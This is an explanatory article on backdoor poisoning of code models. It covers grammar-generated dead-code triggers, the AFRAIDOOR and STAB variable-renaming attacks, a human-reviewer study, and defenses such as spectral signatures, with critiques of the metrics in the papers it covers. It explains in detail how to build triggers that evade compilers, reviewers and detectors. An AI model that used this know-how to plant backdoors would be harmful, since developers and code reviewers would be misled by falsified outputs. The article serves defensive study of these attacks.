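# Renamed identifiers and grammar-generated dead code as tests of backdoor defenses for code models

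## Poisoned training code and how it is detected

A code model is a neural network trained on source code. Some code models write programs, while others summarise functions, find code that matches a query, or label functions as vulnerable or safe. Developers gather most of the training data from public repositories, where anyone can publish. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) showed that an attacker who gets altered examples into that data can plant a backdoor in the model. Whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output the attacker chose, called the target output. It works normally on other inputs.

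Defenders try to find the altered examples before training, or the triggered inputs afterwards, by looking for traces of the trigger. This is harder when the trigger is dead code (code that never runs) generated afresh for each example from a random grammar, or when the attacker changes identifiers, such as variable names, differently in each program.

### From a public repository to a misled reviewer

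A model that summarises functions is trained on functions paired with their docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers write at the top. A common source is CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from popular GitHub repositories. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give an example of an attack in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* The attacker takes a harmless function that reverses a string, adds one line that can never run, and replaces the docstring with "This function is to load train data from the disk safely". The function still reverses strings, so its new description is false. The attacker attaches the same false description to every function that carries the extra line.

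The attacker must then get these functions into someone's training set. They can offer them to a popular project, or publish a repository and inflate its popularity with fake accounts. Inflating popularity helps because some practitioners filter by it. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022) describes practitioners who collect only repositories above some number of stars, such as 600. Neither route is reliable, because the attacker cannot make dataset builders pick a given repository. Wang and colleagues point out that few people would use a ready-made poisoned dataset either, since most practitioners use datasets from a handful of well-known institutions.

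If the functions do get into the training data, the model learns to predict their descriptions, and the odd line is a very good predictor of the repeated sentence. The developer then tests the model on clean code and finds nothing wrong, because the loss in performance is too small to raise suspicion. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) poisoned three models in several ways and measured an average loss of 0.18 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between generated and reference text.

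After deployment, the attacker only needs to submit an input that contains the trigger. For example, some code-review tools now generate descriptions of proposed changes, and reviewers rely on them. An attacker can propose a harmful change that includes the trigger, and a backdoored tool will describe it as safe data loading. A hurried reviewer may then accept the change.

Wang and colleagues put 20 altered functions, each containing the same line of dead code, into a training set of 300,000, and the summariser CodeT5 then gave the target output on 83 percent of inputs containing that line. On the full set of 454,451 functions, 20 altered examples worked between 0 and 14 percent of the time, depending on the model and the trigger, so their claim that 20 examples suffice to implant a backdoor in the full set is true only in a weak sense. Twenty is a realistic number, since half of the repositories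 in the collection contribute at least that many functions. A poisoning rate (the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label) of 1 percent, at the low end of what most papers test, would mean altering about 5,000 functions.

The attacker controls some training examples, including their labels, and later some inputs, but not the training process. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), for example, the attacker cannot change the victim's architecture, optimiser or training settings. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, calls this kind of attack data poisoning and contrasts it with model poisoning, where the attacker also runs the training. The defender has a suspect dataset but knows neither the trigger nor the poisoning rate. Some defenses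 need additional resources, such as a small set of code that the defender knows to be clean.

### Why the trigger goes into dead code or names

A trigger can be a small patch of odd pixels in an image or a stray word in a sentence. Code is easier to break, because one stray symbol can stop a program from compiling.

Lee and colleagues list three conditions for a trigger in code. The program must still compile, or a parser will discard it during data collection. Its behavior must not change, or tests and reviewers will notice. The pattern must also be rare in ordinary code, or clean inputs will set off the backdoor and expose it. The second condition also matters at deployment, when the attacker wants a harmful function to still work after the trigger is added.

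Most edits fail at least one of these requirements. Changes to spacing and line breaks are harmless to the program, but automatic formatters undo them, as Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*. An attacker still has a lot of freedom in two places. One is a statement behind a condition that is never true, which can contain almost anything valid because it never runs. The other is the names of local variables, which can be changed without affecting the program's behavior as long as each variable keeps one name throughout and no two names collide.

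Compilers often cannot delete the dead code. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that the Clang compiler, at its highest optimisation level, does not detect that a sine is never below −2, so it keeps code guarded by such a test.

An attacker can put the same dead code or the same name in every poisoned example, which is called a fixed trigger, or vary it between examples. A grammar trigger is dead code sampled anew for each example from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules with random choices. An input-specific renaming trigger consists of new names computed separately for each program. AFRAIDOOR, the attack that Yang and colleagues introduced, uses this kind of trigger.

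Some triggers use neither dead code nor renamed identifiers. Ye and colleagues build triggers by rewriting live code into a rarer equivalent form, such as changing a "for" loop into a "while" loop. Wang and colleagues hide one of their triggers in a comment.

### Three traces

A backdoored model can act on a trigger only if the trigger affects its internal activations. For each input, these activations form a long vector called a representation. If the trigger has much the same effect on all the poisoned examples, their representations shift together in roughly one direction, and a defender who finds that direction can pick out the poisoned examples. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted this idea from image recognition, where it is called spectral signatures. Simple counts of the words and symbols in each function did not separate poisoned from clean examples, but the internal vectors of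 a trained model did, which shows that the trace is a product of learning. The method assumes that the trigger has a shared effect, which might not hold for a trigger that differs from program to program.

Poisoning also leaves a trace in the program's text. People write repetitive code, so even a crude statistical model can guess much of what comes next. The model's perplexity, a measure of how surprising it finds a text, is low for ordinary code and rises when something is out of place. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, found that inserted triggers raise perplexity, and that a whole line of dead code raises it more than a single odd token. However, the scores of poisoned and clean functions overlapped, so no cut-off on a single function's score separated them well. Attackers need rare triggers to avoid accidental activation, but rare text tends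 to raise perplexity. They might avoid this by combining common names in an unusual way.

The remaining trace appears when a defender deletes parts of the code. *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a C function that fails to check whether a memory request succeeded. A backdoored model labels the function safe, but labels it vulnerable when the defender removes the trigger, a one-line declaration of an unused variable. The paper assumes a stronger attacker than the one above, one who also trains and publishes the model, but the test itself requires only the model's outputs. *CodePurify* (2024) similarly looks for predictions that change when the defender masks a single statement. Both methods work only if one fragment accounts for most of the trigger's influence, which may not be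 true when the trigger consists of names scattered through a whole function.

### Counting what a detector catches

Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, of which 500 are poisoned. A detector flags 750, and 450 of those really are poisoned.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Clean | 300 | 9,200 | 9,500 |
| Total | 750 | 9,250 | 10,000 |

The poisoning rate is 500 out of 10,000, or 5 percent. *A Survey of Trojans in Neural Models of Source Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2023) defines the other three measures. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags, here 450 of 500, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, here 450 of 750, or 60 percent. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that the detector flags, here 300 of 9,500, or about 3 percent.

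Papers in this field do not always define "false positive rate" the same way. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the share of flagged examples that are clean, which is one minus the precision. By that definition, the rate in the table is 40 percent instead of 3. Yang and colleagues seem to use the same definition in a test with human reviewers, where they report false positive rates of 95 to 100 percent for people who found almost none of the AFRAIDOOR examples. If the rate were instead the share of clean examples that are flagged, those reviewers would have marked nearly every clean function while missing almost all the poisoned ones, which is hard to believe.

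Yang and colleagues' printed formula for "detection success rate" divides the number of poisoned examples caught by the number of examples removed, which is precision. But in their table, the defender removes 1.5 times as many examples as there are poisoned ones, so precision cannot exceed 67 percent. They report values above 99 percent there, so those figures can only be recall.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model produces the target output. Without a defense, it hardly differs between triggers: Le and colleagues measured 100 percent for fixed triggers, grammar triggers and AFRAIDOOR at a poisoning rate of 1 percent. The rate under defense is more informative, but papers calculate it with different denominators. Suppose an attacker sends 100 triggered inputs, a filter stops 60, and 30 of the remaining 40 produce the target output. Yang and colleagues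 divide by all triggered inputs and would report 30 percent. Le and colleagues cite that earlier paper for the measure, but their formula divides by the inputs that got past the filter, which gives 75 percent. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi clean only the training data, retrain, and test the new model without filtering its inputs.

A detector with high recall can still leave enough poisoned examples to implant a backdoor. In the table, 90 percent recall leaves 50 poisoned examples among 9,250, a poisoning rate of just over 0.5 percent. Wang and colleagues, with training sets of 10,000, found success rates above 95 percent for every model and trigger they tried once the rate passed 0.5 percent, so a backdoor could well survive that detector. However, they trained on one example at a time, which favours the attacker, and the examples a detector misses may be less effective than average at implanting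 the backdoor. Le and colleagues directly compared recall with the success of the defense after retraining, across many settings of one detector. The rank correlation was only 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it was about zero at poisoning rates of 5 and 10 percent. The share of unflagged examples that are clean, which is 99.5 percent in the table, was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.76.

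### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Yang and colleagues call AFRAIDOOR's triggers adaptive because they vary with the input, giving each program different names in different positions. Elsewhere in computer security, an adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack against it. Sun and colleagues use the word in this sense when they ask how well their detector works against "adaptive attacks". The terms "input-specific renaming trigger" and "defense-aware attacker" help keep the two meanings apart.

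An attacker who uses input-specific triggers is not necessarily defense-aware. In AFRAIDOOR, the attacker trains a surrogate for the victim's model and looks for names that push the surrogate towards the target output. Yang and colleagues expected triggers made this way to be harder to find, and they tested them against existing defenses afterwards, but the procedure itself doesn't use a detector, so it would choose the same names whichever defense the victim used. Conversely, a defense-aware attacker might use a single fixed name if the victim's detector overlooks it.

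*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) presents a renaming attack intended to stay effective when defenses are in place. This is closer to the security sense of "adaptive", though a general aim of evasion is still weaker than an attack fitted to one known detector. The difference matters most when a defense succeeds. If a detector catches AFRAIDOOR, it has handled names that vary from program to program, but that result doesn't show how it would fare against an attacker who had read its description.

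## How grammar and renaming triggers are built

### Drawing dead code from a grammar

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi define a backdoor by two operations. A trigger operation t turns a program x into a triggered version, t(x), and a target operation r turns the correct output y into the attacker's output, r(y). If F is the trained model, the attack success rate is the probability that F(t(x)) equals r(y) for a random example. In their experiments, the fixed trigger is a statement that prints "fail" if a random number between 0 and 1 is negative. For a grammar trigger, t is itself random.

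The grammar consists of a few rules, most of which offer several options with equal probability. Each generated statement opens with "if" or "while", followed by a condition that compares a number with a threshold. The number is the sine, cosine, exponential or square root of a value between 0 and 1, or a fresh random number. The threshold can be any value from −100 to 100 that makes the comparison false. The body either prints a message or raises an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program. The message is one of twelve stock words, such as "warning" or "delete", or a string of four random letters.

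Two passes through the rules might go like this:

| Choice | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening word | if | while |
| Number | the sine of 0.62 | a random number |
| Comparison | is greater than | is less than |
| Threshold | 37.15 | −58.40 |
| Action | print | raise an exception |
| Message | "flag" | "qzvb" |

Sample A prints "flag" if the sine of 0.62 is greater than 37.15. No sine exceeds 1, so it never prints. Sample B raises an exception while a random number between 0 and 1 is below −58.40, which is also impossible.

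These two statements share almost no words, and with so many possible thresholds and messages, exact repeats are rare. A defender who searched the training set for duplicated lines would find few. But there are only 20 combinations of opening word, function and action (two times five times two), all about equally likely. The Java training set held about 490,000 methods, so a poisoning rate of 1 percent means roughly 5,000 poisoned examples, and each combination appears about 250 times. Every sample also has the same structure, a numerical test followed by a message that the program prints or raises. The five functions only produce values between 0 and about 2.7, while the thresholds spread over a range of 200, so nearly every sample compares a small number with one far from it.

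### Why compilers leave it in place

A defender could try to delete all dead code before training. Compilers routinely do this, but only when quick, simple analyses can prove that the code never runs. These analyses usually treat the result of a call to a mathematical function as an unknown number, which is why Clang kept the code that was set to run only if a sine was below −2.

A verifier, which is slower, can translate a condition into a logical formula and pass it to a solver, which searches for values that make the formula true. If there are none, the code guarded by the condition is dead. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi report that JBMC, a verifier for Java, also failed to prove that a sine is never below −2. They add that an attacker could easily construct other conditions that are hard for solvers, so adding support for sines to a tool would not solve the problem.

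Their example is harder to remove than most of what their grammar produces. It uses the sine of an unknown x, whereas the grammar always fills in a number. A tool that knows which function "sin" refers to could calculate the sine of 0.62, compare it with 37.15 and delete the statement. Only the samples with a random number require knowledge of a function's range. A cleaning tool written for this grammar would therefore probably remove all of its dead code, but the defender doesn't know which grammar the attacker used.

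The claim about Clang also dates from 2020. The development version of LLVM, the compiler framework that includes Clang, now contains code for tracking the possible range of a decimal number. The sine example requires this kind of reasoning, although the compiler would still need to know that sines stay between −1 and 1. In any case, people who build training sets collect source text and don't need to run it through an optimising compiler. The experiments used Java and Python, which Clang doesn't compile.

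### How well the grammar trigger works

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi trained models to predict a method's name from its body. One model, seq2seq, reads the code as a sequence of words and symbols. The other, code2seq, reads paths through the program's syntax tree. They first tried a static target, meaning the same output for every triggered input, in this case the method name "create entry". Without any defense, the attack success rates in percent were:

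| Model and language | Fixed, 1% poisoned | Grammar, 1% poisoned | Fixed, 5% poisoned | Grammar, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, Java | 99.9 | 97.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| seq2seq, Python | 97.8 | 96.9 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| code2seq, Java | 93.6 | 94.6 | 97.4 | 96.9 |
| code2seq, Python | 97.9 | 78.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 |

The researchers expected the grammar trigger to be harder to implant than the fixed one and were surprised that it did almost as well. In their main results it succeeds between 94.6 and 99.9 percent of the time. They put the exception, 78.0 percent for code2seq on Python, in the appendix because that model predicted Python names poorly even without poisoning. At a 5 percent poisoning rate, the gap between the two triggers closes for that model too. The grammar trigger probably works because its samples share a skeleton, so a model that has seen a few thousand of them can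 recognise the type without memorising any.

The backdoors were far less reliable with a dynamic target, where the attacker wants an output that depends on the input. In this case, the model had to put "new" in front of the name it would otherwise have predicted. The grammar trigger achieved this for 26 to 28 percent of Java methods at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, and for 59 to 68 percent at a rate of 10 percent. In Python it never exceeded 19 percent, and doubling the poisoning rate made almost no difference. The fixed trigger did about as badly, so the variation in the dead code did not cause the low success rates. Poor method naming alone doesn't explain them either, because adding "new" to the model's usual prediction counts as a success even if that prediction is wrong. The model has to recognise the trigger and then otherwise ignore it, which is harder than always giving one answer.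 Later work on renaming triggers uses static targets, so its high success rates are comparable only with those in the table above.

### Letting a surrogate choose the names

AFRAIDOOR renames variables instead of adding statements. Its triggers come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a trained model give a wrong answer. Earlier researchers had found that renaming a few variables can be enough to change a code model's output, even if nobody has poisoned the model. Yang and colleagues use the same kind of renaming to produce triggers, then poison the training data with them.

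The attacker first trains the surrogate model on clean code. Yang and colleagues chose a small recurrent network, an older and simpler design than the three pre-trained models they attacked (CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5), to avoid assuming any knowledge of the victim's model. A small surrogate is also faster to work with.

The attacker then masks the names of all local variables in a function and gives the masked code to the surrogate. For each blank, the attacker estimates how far each candidate word would push the surrogate's output towards the target. Since a variable must keep one name throughout, the attacker averages these estimates over all the places where the variable occurs and picks the best word. If that word is not a legal name, or the program already uses it, the attacker takes the next best one. Finally, the attacker replaces the function's label with the target output and adds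 the renamed function to the training data. To trigger the backdoor later, the attacker uses the same surrogate to rename the variables of a new function in the same way.

*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, the 2026 paper on AFRAIDOOR's successor, gives the example of a variable called "path", which might become "data" if the target has to do with data. Either name would look normal in many programs. A different function has different variables, in different places and with different code around them, so it gets other names, and a defender has no fixed line to search for.

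The poisoned examples differ in their text, but they all have the same target output. An attacker could instead look for names that make the surrogate give any wrong output, but Yang and colleagues expected such names to vary a lot from one function to the next. Names that all push towards one output should affect the model in a more similar way. The attack depends on this similarity because it gives the victim's model something consistent to learn.

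### Why renaming might be harder to detect

Yang and colleagues give three reasons why these triggers should be harder to detect than dead code. First, renaming replaces single words and leaves the program's structure alone, so a poisoned function stays closer to the original. Second, the attacker chooses the new names to suit the target output. When an ordinary function is relabeled "load data", the label clashes with the code, and the model's decision boundary (the dividing line between inputs that get different outputs) has to bend to fit it. The boundary needs to bend less if the new names already make the function look like it loads data. Third, every function gets different names, so the poisoned examples shouldn't cluster in the model's representations.

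A drawing of points on either side of a line explains the idea, but it isn't a measurement. The argument about finer edits is the weakest part. Renaming disturbs the program's structure less than inserting dead code does, but it doesn't necessarily change less of the text. Renaming five local variables that are each used four times changes 20 words, while an inserted line of dead code might add a dozen words and symbols.

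The argument about the target seems sound for the surrogate, since the attacker chose the names for their effect on it. The names may or may not change the victim's representations in the same way, and a defender examines either those representations or a third model's.

The claim that the examples won't cluster is in tension with the decision to aim at a single target. If the names all push the model towards one output, they may well push its representations in a similar direction too, even when no two functions share a name. Only tests on the victim model can show whether this happens, and the result matters a great deal for spectral signatures.

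### What the attacker gives up

Yang and colleagues compared AFRAIDOOR with dead code on two tasks, summarising Python functions and predicting their names. They poisoned 5 percent of 300,000 training examples, or 15,000 functions. Without a defense, fixed and grammar triggers both succeeded 100 percent of the time on all three models. AFRAIDOOR was a little less reliable:

| Victim model | Summarising functions | Predicting names |
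|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| PLBART | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| CodeT5 | 95.5% | 98.2% |

An attacker who can try several inputs would hardly notice the difference. BLEU on clean code fell by about 0.2 points with both AFRAIDOOR and the grammar trigger, and by 0.1 with the fixed trigger. Statistical tests found no significant difference between AFRAIDOOR and either kind of dead code, but with six comparisons per test, they could have detected only a fairly consistent difference.

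The functions on which AFRAIDOOR failed were 50 tokens long on average (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol), while those on which it succeeded averaged 77. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a short function has few variables, so the attacker has few places in which to push the output towards the target. This is plausible, although length is only a rough stand-in for the number of variables. A renaming trigger combines several small pushes and doesn't work if there are too few of them, whereas a line of dead code is a complete trigger wherever the attacker puts it, even in a function of three lines.

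The attacker can avoid this by choosing longer functions to poison. Avoiding it is harder at deployment, because the code the attacker wants to disguise may be short.

### Three engineers look for the triggers

People sometimes read through training data and may notice something odd that an automatic detector misses. Yang and colleagues asked three software engineers, each with at least four years of Python experience, to look for poisoned functions in three sets of 375 functions. Each set came from a training set with a 5 percent poisoning rate and contained one kind of trigger. The engineers had learned what data poisoning and backdoors are, but not what the triggers looked like.

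| Trigger | Poisoned functions found, by engineer | Average found | Time in minutes, by engineer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | 45, 17, 70 | 44 |
| Grammar | 86.67%, 80%, 100% | 88.89% | 80, 40, 83 | 67 |
| AFRAIDOOR | 0%, 6.67%, 6.67% | 4.45% | 147, 120, 112 | 126 |

The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each set seems to have contained 15 poisoned functions. If so, the engineers together made 45 out of 45 possible correct identifications for the fixed trigger, 40 for the grammar trigger and 2 for AFRAIDOOR. If the false positive rate is the share of flagged functions that were clean, the two engineers who each found one AFRAIDOOR example had flagged 20 and 23 functions. Picking that many at random from the 375 would also have found about one, so these two engineers did no better than chance after about two hours of reading.

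In interviews afterwards, one engineer described skimming the set with the fixed trigger and noticing the same exception statement three times. The engineer then searched for it in the editor and found the rest almost at once. Another tried to do the same with the grammar trigger, but no two statements matched, so the engineer had to reread the code and look for similar ones. This took longer but still worked in most cases, which suggests that people recognise the structure of the dead code much as the models do. With AFRAIDOOR there was nothing to recognise, and one engineer ended up flagging whatever code looked messy. After hearing how the attack works, that engineer said a reader would have to keep the whole program in mind to see such a pattern.

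Even with only three participants, the difference in detection is too large to doubt. All three engineers found nearly everything in the dead-code sets and almost nothing in the AFRAIDOOR set. All three also took longest over AFRAIDOOR and were quickest with the fixed trigger. The study can't show that reviewers in general would find 4 percent rather than, say, 15, or that 89 percent for the grammar trigger is really lower than 100. Yang and colleagues report that the differences in time and detection are significant at p < 0.01, using a rank-sum test, which compares the order of the values in two groups. But if the test compared three engineers' results in one condition with the same engineers' results in another, the smallest two-sided p-value it could produce is 0.1. The reported p-values shouldn't count as evidence for the difference in detection.

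The engineers also didn't know that the trigger might be in the names. A reviewer who had read about AFRAIDOOR might look for variables whose names don't suit their purpose, but the study didn't test how well that would work.

The poisoning rate matters even more. The engineer could search for the exception statement because it had appeared several times in the 375 sampled functions. If an attacker plants 20 functions in a training set of 300,000, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a sample of 375 will usually contain none of them, so sampling by hand offers hardly any protection against fixed triggers either.

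These figures come from an August 2023 preprint, whose summary still has the placeholder "xx%" for the difference in working time. The article appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2024. Its abstract repeats the preprint's headline results on automatic detection and the finding that all the attacks succeed almost perfectly without a defense. The abstract for Yang and colleagues' November 2025 conference talk gives the same success rates under defense as the preprint. Neither abstract mentions the human study, so the study's numbers are best treated as preliminary.

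### When the surrogate learns from different code

Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the victim's model but a good deal about its data. They trained the surrogate on clean functions from CodeSearchNet, which the victim models were also trained on. An attacker who publishes a few repositories and hopes a dataset builder will collect them doesn't know what else the dataset will contain.

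*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* introduces STAB, an attack for this more realistic case. Like AFRAIDOOR, STAB uses a surrogate to rename local variables, but it trains the surrogate and chooses the names differently.

The change to the surrogate is based on the shape of the loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The loss is like a landscape in which each position is a setting of the model's weights and the height is the error. A trained model sits in a valley. If the valley is narrow, a small change in the weights raises the error sharply, and if it is wide, the error barely changes. STAB's developers argue that names chosen using a model in a narrow valley exploit quirks of that model and its data, which a victim trained on other code won't share. Names chosen using a model in a wide valley should reflect more general patterns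 in code and therefore work on the victim too.

Surrogates are trained with an existing method, sharpness-aware minimisation, to get them into a wide valley. Ordinary training looks for weights θ with a low loss L(θ). This method instead minimises the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of θ, which is the maximum of L(θ + δ) over all changes δ up to a given size. Each training step first moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights.

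AFRAIDOOR picks each variable's name separately, although the effect of one name may depend on the others. STAB instead optimises all the names in a function together. It replaces each name with a weighted mixture of candidates, adjusts the weights jointly, and then draws actual names from the mixtures. It penalises giving one variable two names or two variables the same name.

The tests used three collections of Python code: Py150 (GitHub files from before 2016), CodeSearchNet, and a corpus of published packages. The developers trained surrogates on each collection and used them to attack victims trained on each of the three, which gives nine combinations. They did this for two victim models, PLBART and CodeT5, and for the two tasks that Yang and colleagues had used. The table shows attack success rates (in percent) without a defense, averaged over models and tasks.

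| Victim's training data | AFRAIDOOR, surrogate trained on same collection | AFRAIDOOR, surrogate trained on another | STAB, surrogate trained on same collection | STAB, surrogate trained on another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Py150 | 78.7 | 66.2 | 79.2 | 78.0 |
| CodeSearchNet | 95.4 | 90.2 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Packages | 81.3 | 76.0 | 82.4 | 81.4 |

AFRAIDOOR loses between 5 and 12 points when the surrogate and the victim are trained on different datasets, while STAB loses about one. The two attacks are nearly equal when the datasets match, so STAB's advantage comes almost entirely from transferring better between datasets. The AFRAIDOOR results on CodeSearchNet are also close to those of Yang and colleagues, which makes it less likely that STAB's developers ran AFRAIDOOR badly.

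The paper reports that STAB's average success across datasets is 80.1 percent and that it leads AFRAIDOOR by 12.4 percent. But the detailed results for all the mismatched pairs average 85.0 percent for STAB and 77.5 percent for AFRAIDOOR, a lead of 7.5 points. The caption of those results also reverses the direction of transfer, since the printed averages are correct only if the rows stand for the surrogate's data and the columns for the victim's.

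The victim's training data affects AFRAIDOOR's success more than whether the surrogate's data matches it. The attack succeeds more often against a CodeSearchNet victim with a mismatched surrogate than against a Py150 victim with a matched one. This may be partly because CodeSearchNet has the longest functions of the three collections, which give the attacker more names to change. Length can't be the only reason, though, because in the name-prediction task the functions from the packages are shorter on average than those from Py150, yet victims trained on them are easier to attack.

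Both of STAB's changes contribute to its results. With PLBART as the victim, training the surrogate in the ordinary way lowers the results by 1.6 to 5.5 points, and choosing names one at a time lowers them by 0.7 to 3.4. This fits the explanation based on wide and narrow valleys. Part of AFRAIDOOR's loss might also have a simpler explanation. Programmers in different communities use different words, so a name that suggests loading data in one collection may suggest it less strongly in another.

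STAB's attacker is more realistic than AFRAIDOOR's in how much they know about the data, but not in how much of it they control. The experiments again poison 5 percent of the training data by default, or 7,500 of the 150,000 functions in the CodeSearchNet training set.

### What the poisoned examples have in common

STAB became less effective when its developers widened the neighbourhood in the surrogate's training too far. They think the triggers grew so varied that the victim's model could no longer learn a consistent link between them and the target. If this is right, there is a limit to how different poisoned examples can be, because the model needs them to have something in common in order to learn the backdoor. The kinds of trigger differ in where this common element is, as the table shows, and a defense can only work if it looks there.

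| | Fixed trigger | Grammar trigger | Renaming trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the program | The same dead statement added | A newly drawn dead statement added | Local variables renamed, nothing added |
| Shared text | The whole statement | A small stock of keywords, functions and messages | No set words, though names may recur because they all serve one target |
| Shared structure | An always-false test before a print or an exception | An always-false test before a print or an exception | None, since each program keeps its own structure |
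| Where the trigger is | In one statement | In one statement | Wherever the renamed variables occur |
| Effect of a short function | The trigger is still complete | The trigger is still complete | Fewer names, so a weaker trigger |
| Shared label (static target) | The target output | The target output | The target output |
| Link to the target before poisoning | None intended | None intended | The names already push a surrogate towards it |

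## Spectral signatures and the assumption of a shared direction

Spectral signatures are more likely to detect a trigger that varies from program to program if the trigger moves the representations far in a common direction, compared with the ordinary differences between functions.

### The algorithm

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed the method for image classifiers. The defender needs no clean data, only the suspect dataset and an upper bound ε on the share of it that the attacker has poisoned. The steps are:

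1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Run every training example x through the model and record its representation R(x).
3. Subtract the mean representation from each one, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
4. Find the top right singular vector of M, called v. This is the direction in which the representations vary most.
5. Give each example the outlier score ((R(x) − mean) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
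6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones.
7. Train a new model from scratch on the rest.

The first step implants the backdoor that the defender wants to avoid, but the method depends on it because training strengthens whatever features respond to the trigger, which moves the poisoned examples away from the clean ones. When Tran and colleagues tried the method directly on the images, without a model, the signal was too weak to detect.

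In one test, they added pictures of cars, each with a small mark and the label "cat", to the pictures of cats. The largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031, so most of the new variation lay in a single direction. In most tests, no more than 10 of the 250 or 500 poisoned images remained after the removal, and the backdoor disappeared after retraining.

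They ran steps 2 to 6 separately for each label, which makes the poison easier to find. Their 250 poisoned images are 0.5 percent of a dataset of 50,000, but about 5 percent of the images with the target label. A code summariser has no such labels, because nearly every function has its own description. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi therefore ran the method on the whole training set at once, where the poisoned share is smaller. Grouping functions with identical descriptions wouldn't help, because if every poisoned function has the same odd sentence as its description, that group will contain hardly any clean functions and the poisoned ones won't be outliers. A defender could find such a sentence by counting repeats, but counting is much less useful if the target is a common method name such as "load data".

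Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also replaced the single direction v with the top k singular vectors. The new score is the length of the centred representation after projection onto those k directions. With k = 1, this ranks the examples as before. They used k = 10 because they reasoned that an inserted statement changes a program's structure and might affect many dimensions of the representation, whereas the image triggers were single pixels or small shapes.

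### How far the trigger has to move the representations

Tran and colleagues define when the method should work. Let μ be the mean of the mixed data and v its direction of greatest variance. The clean and poisoned examples are "ε-spectrally separable" if there is a threshold t > 0 such that

- fewer than a share ε of the clean examples have |(X − μ) · v| > t, and
- fewer than a share ε of the poisoned examples have |(X − μ) · v| < t.

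A single cut-off on the distance along v then separates nearly all the poisoned examples from nearly all the clean ones. Tran and colleagues prove that this holds if the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The required distance grows as poisoning becomes rarer. If an attacker poisons a tenth as many examples, the trigger has to move them about 3.2 times as far for the guarantee to hold.

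The proof rests on a formula for the covariance of the mixture:

Σ(mixture) = (1 − ε) Σ(clean) + ε Σ(poisoned) + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ

Here Δ is the difference between the two means. The first two terms average the variation within each group. The last term adds variance only along Δ. If it is large enough, the direction of greatest variance must be roughly that of Δ.

Suppose representations have two dimensions. Clean functions have a variance of 4 along the first axis, perhaps because they differ in length, and a variance of 1 along the second. The trigger moves a share e of the examples by a distance d along the second axis without changing their spread. By the formula, the variance along the second axis becomes 1 + e(1 − e)d².

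| Poisoned share e | Shift d | Variance, first axis | Variance, second axis | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 4 | 1 + 4.75 = 5.75 | Second axis |
| 0.5% | 10 | 4 | 1 + 0.50 = 1.50 | First axis |
| 5% | 6 | 4 | 1 + 1.71 = 2.71 | First axis |

The method works when 5 percent of the examples are poisoned and the shift is 10. Relative to the overall mean, the clean examples are centred on −0.5 along the second axis and the poisoned ones on 9.5, so typical scores are about 1 and 90. Discarding the top 7.5 percent of scores removes all the poisoned examples and a few clean functions. The theorem guarantees success only for shifts of about 22 or more, so its bound is conservative.

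With 0.5 percent of the data poisoned, the poisoned examples are still 10 standard deviations away from the clean ones along the second axis, where they would be easy to spot. But the algorithm ranks examples along the first axis, where the two groups look the same. Removing 0.75 percent of the data therefore catches about 0.75 percent of the poisoned examples, no better than removing functions at random. The shift would have to be about 25 standard deviations for the second axis to become the top direction.

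With a shift of 6 and a 5 percent poisoning rate, one vector again catches 7.5 percent of the poisoned functions, no better than chance. Adding the second vector raises recall to about 93 percent if both groups are normally distributed. Using both vectors still misses some poisoned functions because a few clean ones lie far enough out along the first axis to outrank them.

A second vector always helps in this example because there are only two dimensions. Real representations have hundreds, and the trigger's direction could rank fifth or fiftieth. Each extra vector also adds ordinary variation to the scores, so the defender can't just use all of them.

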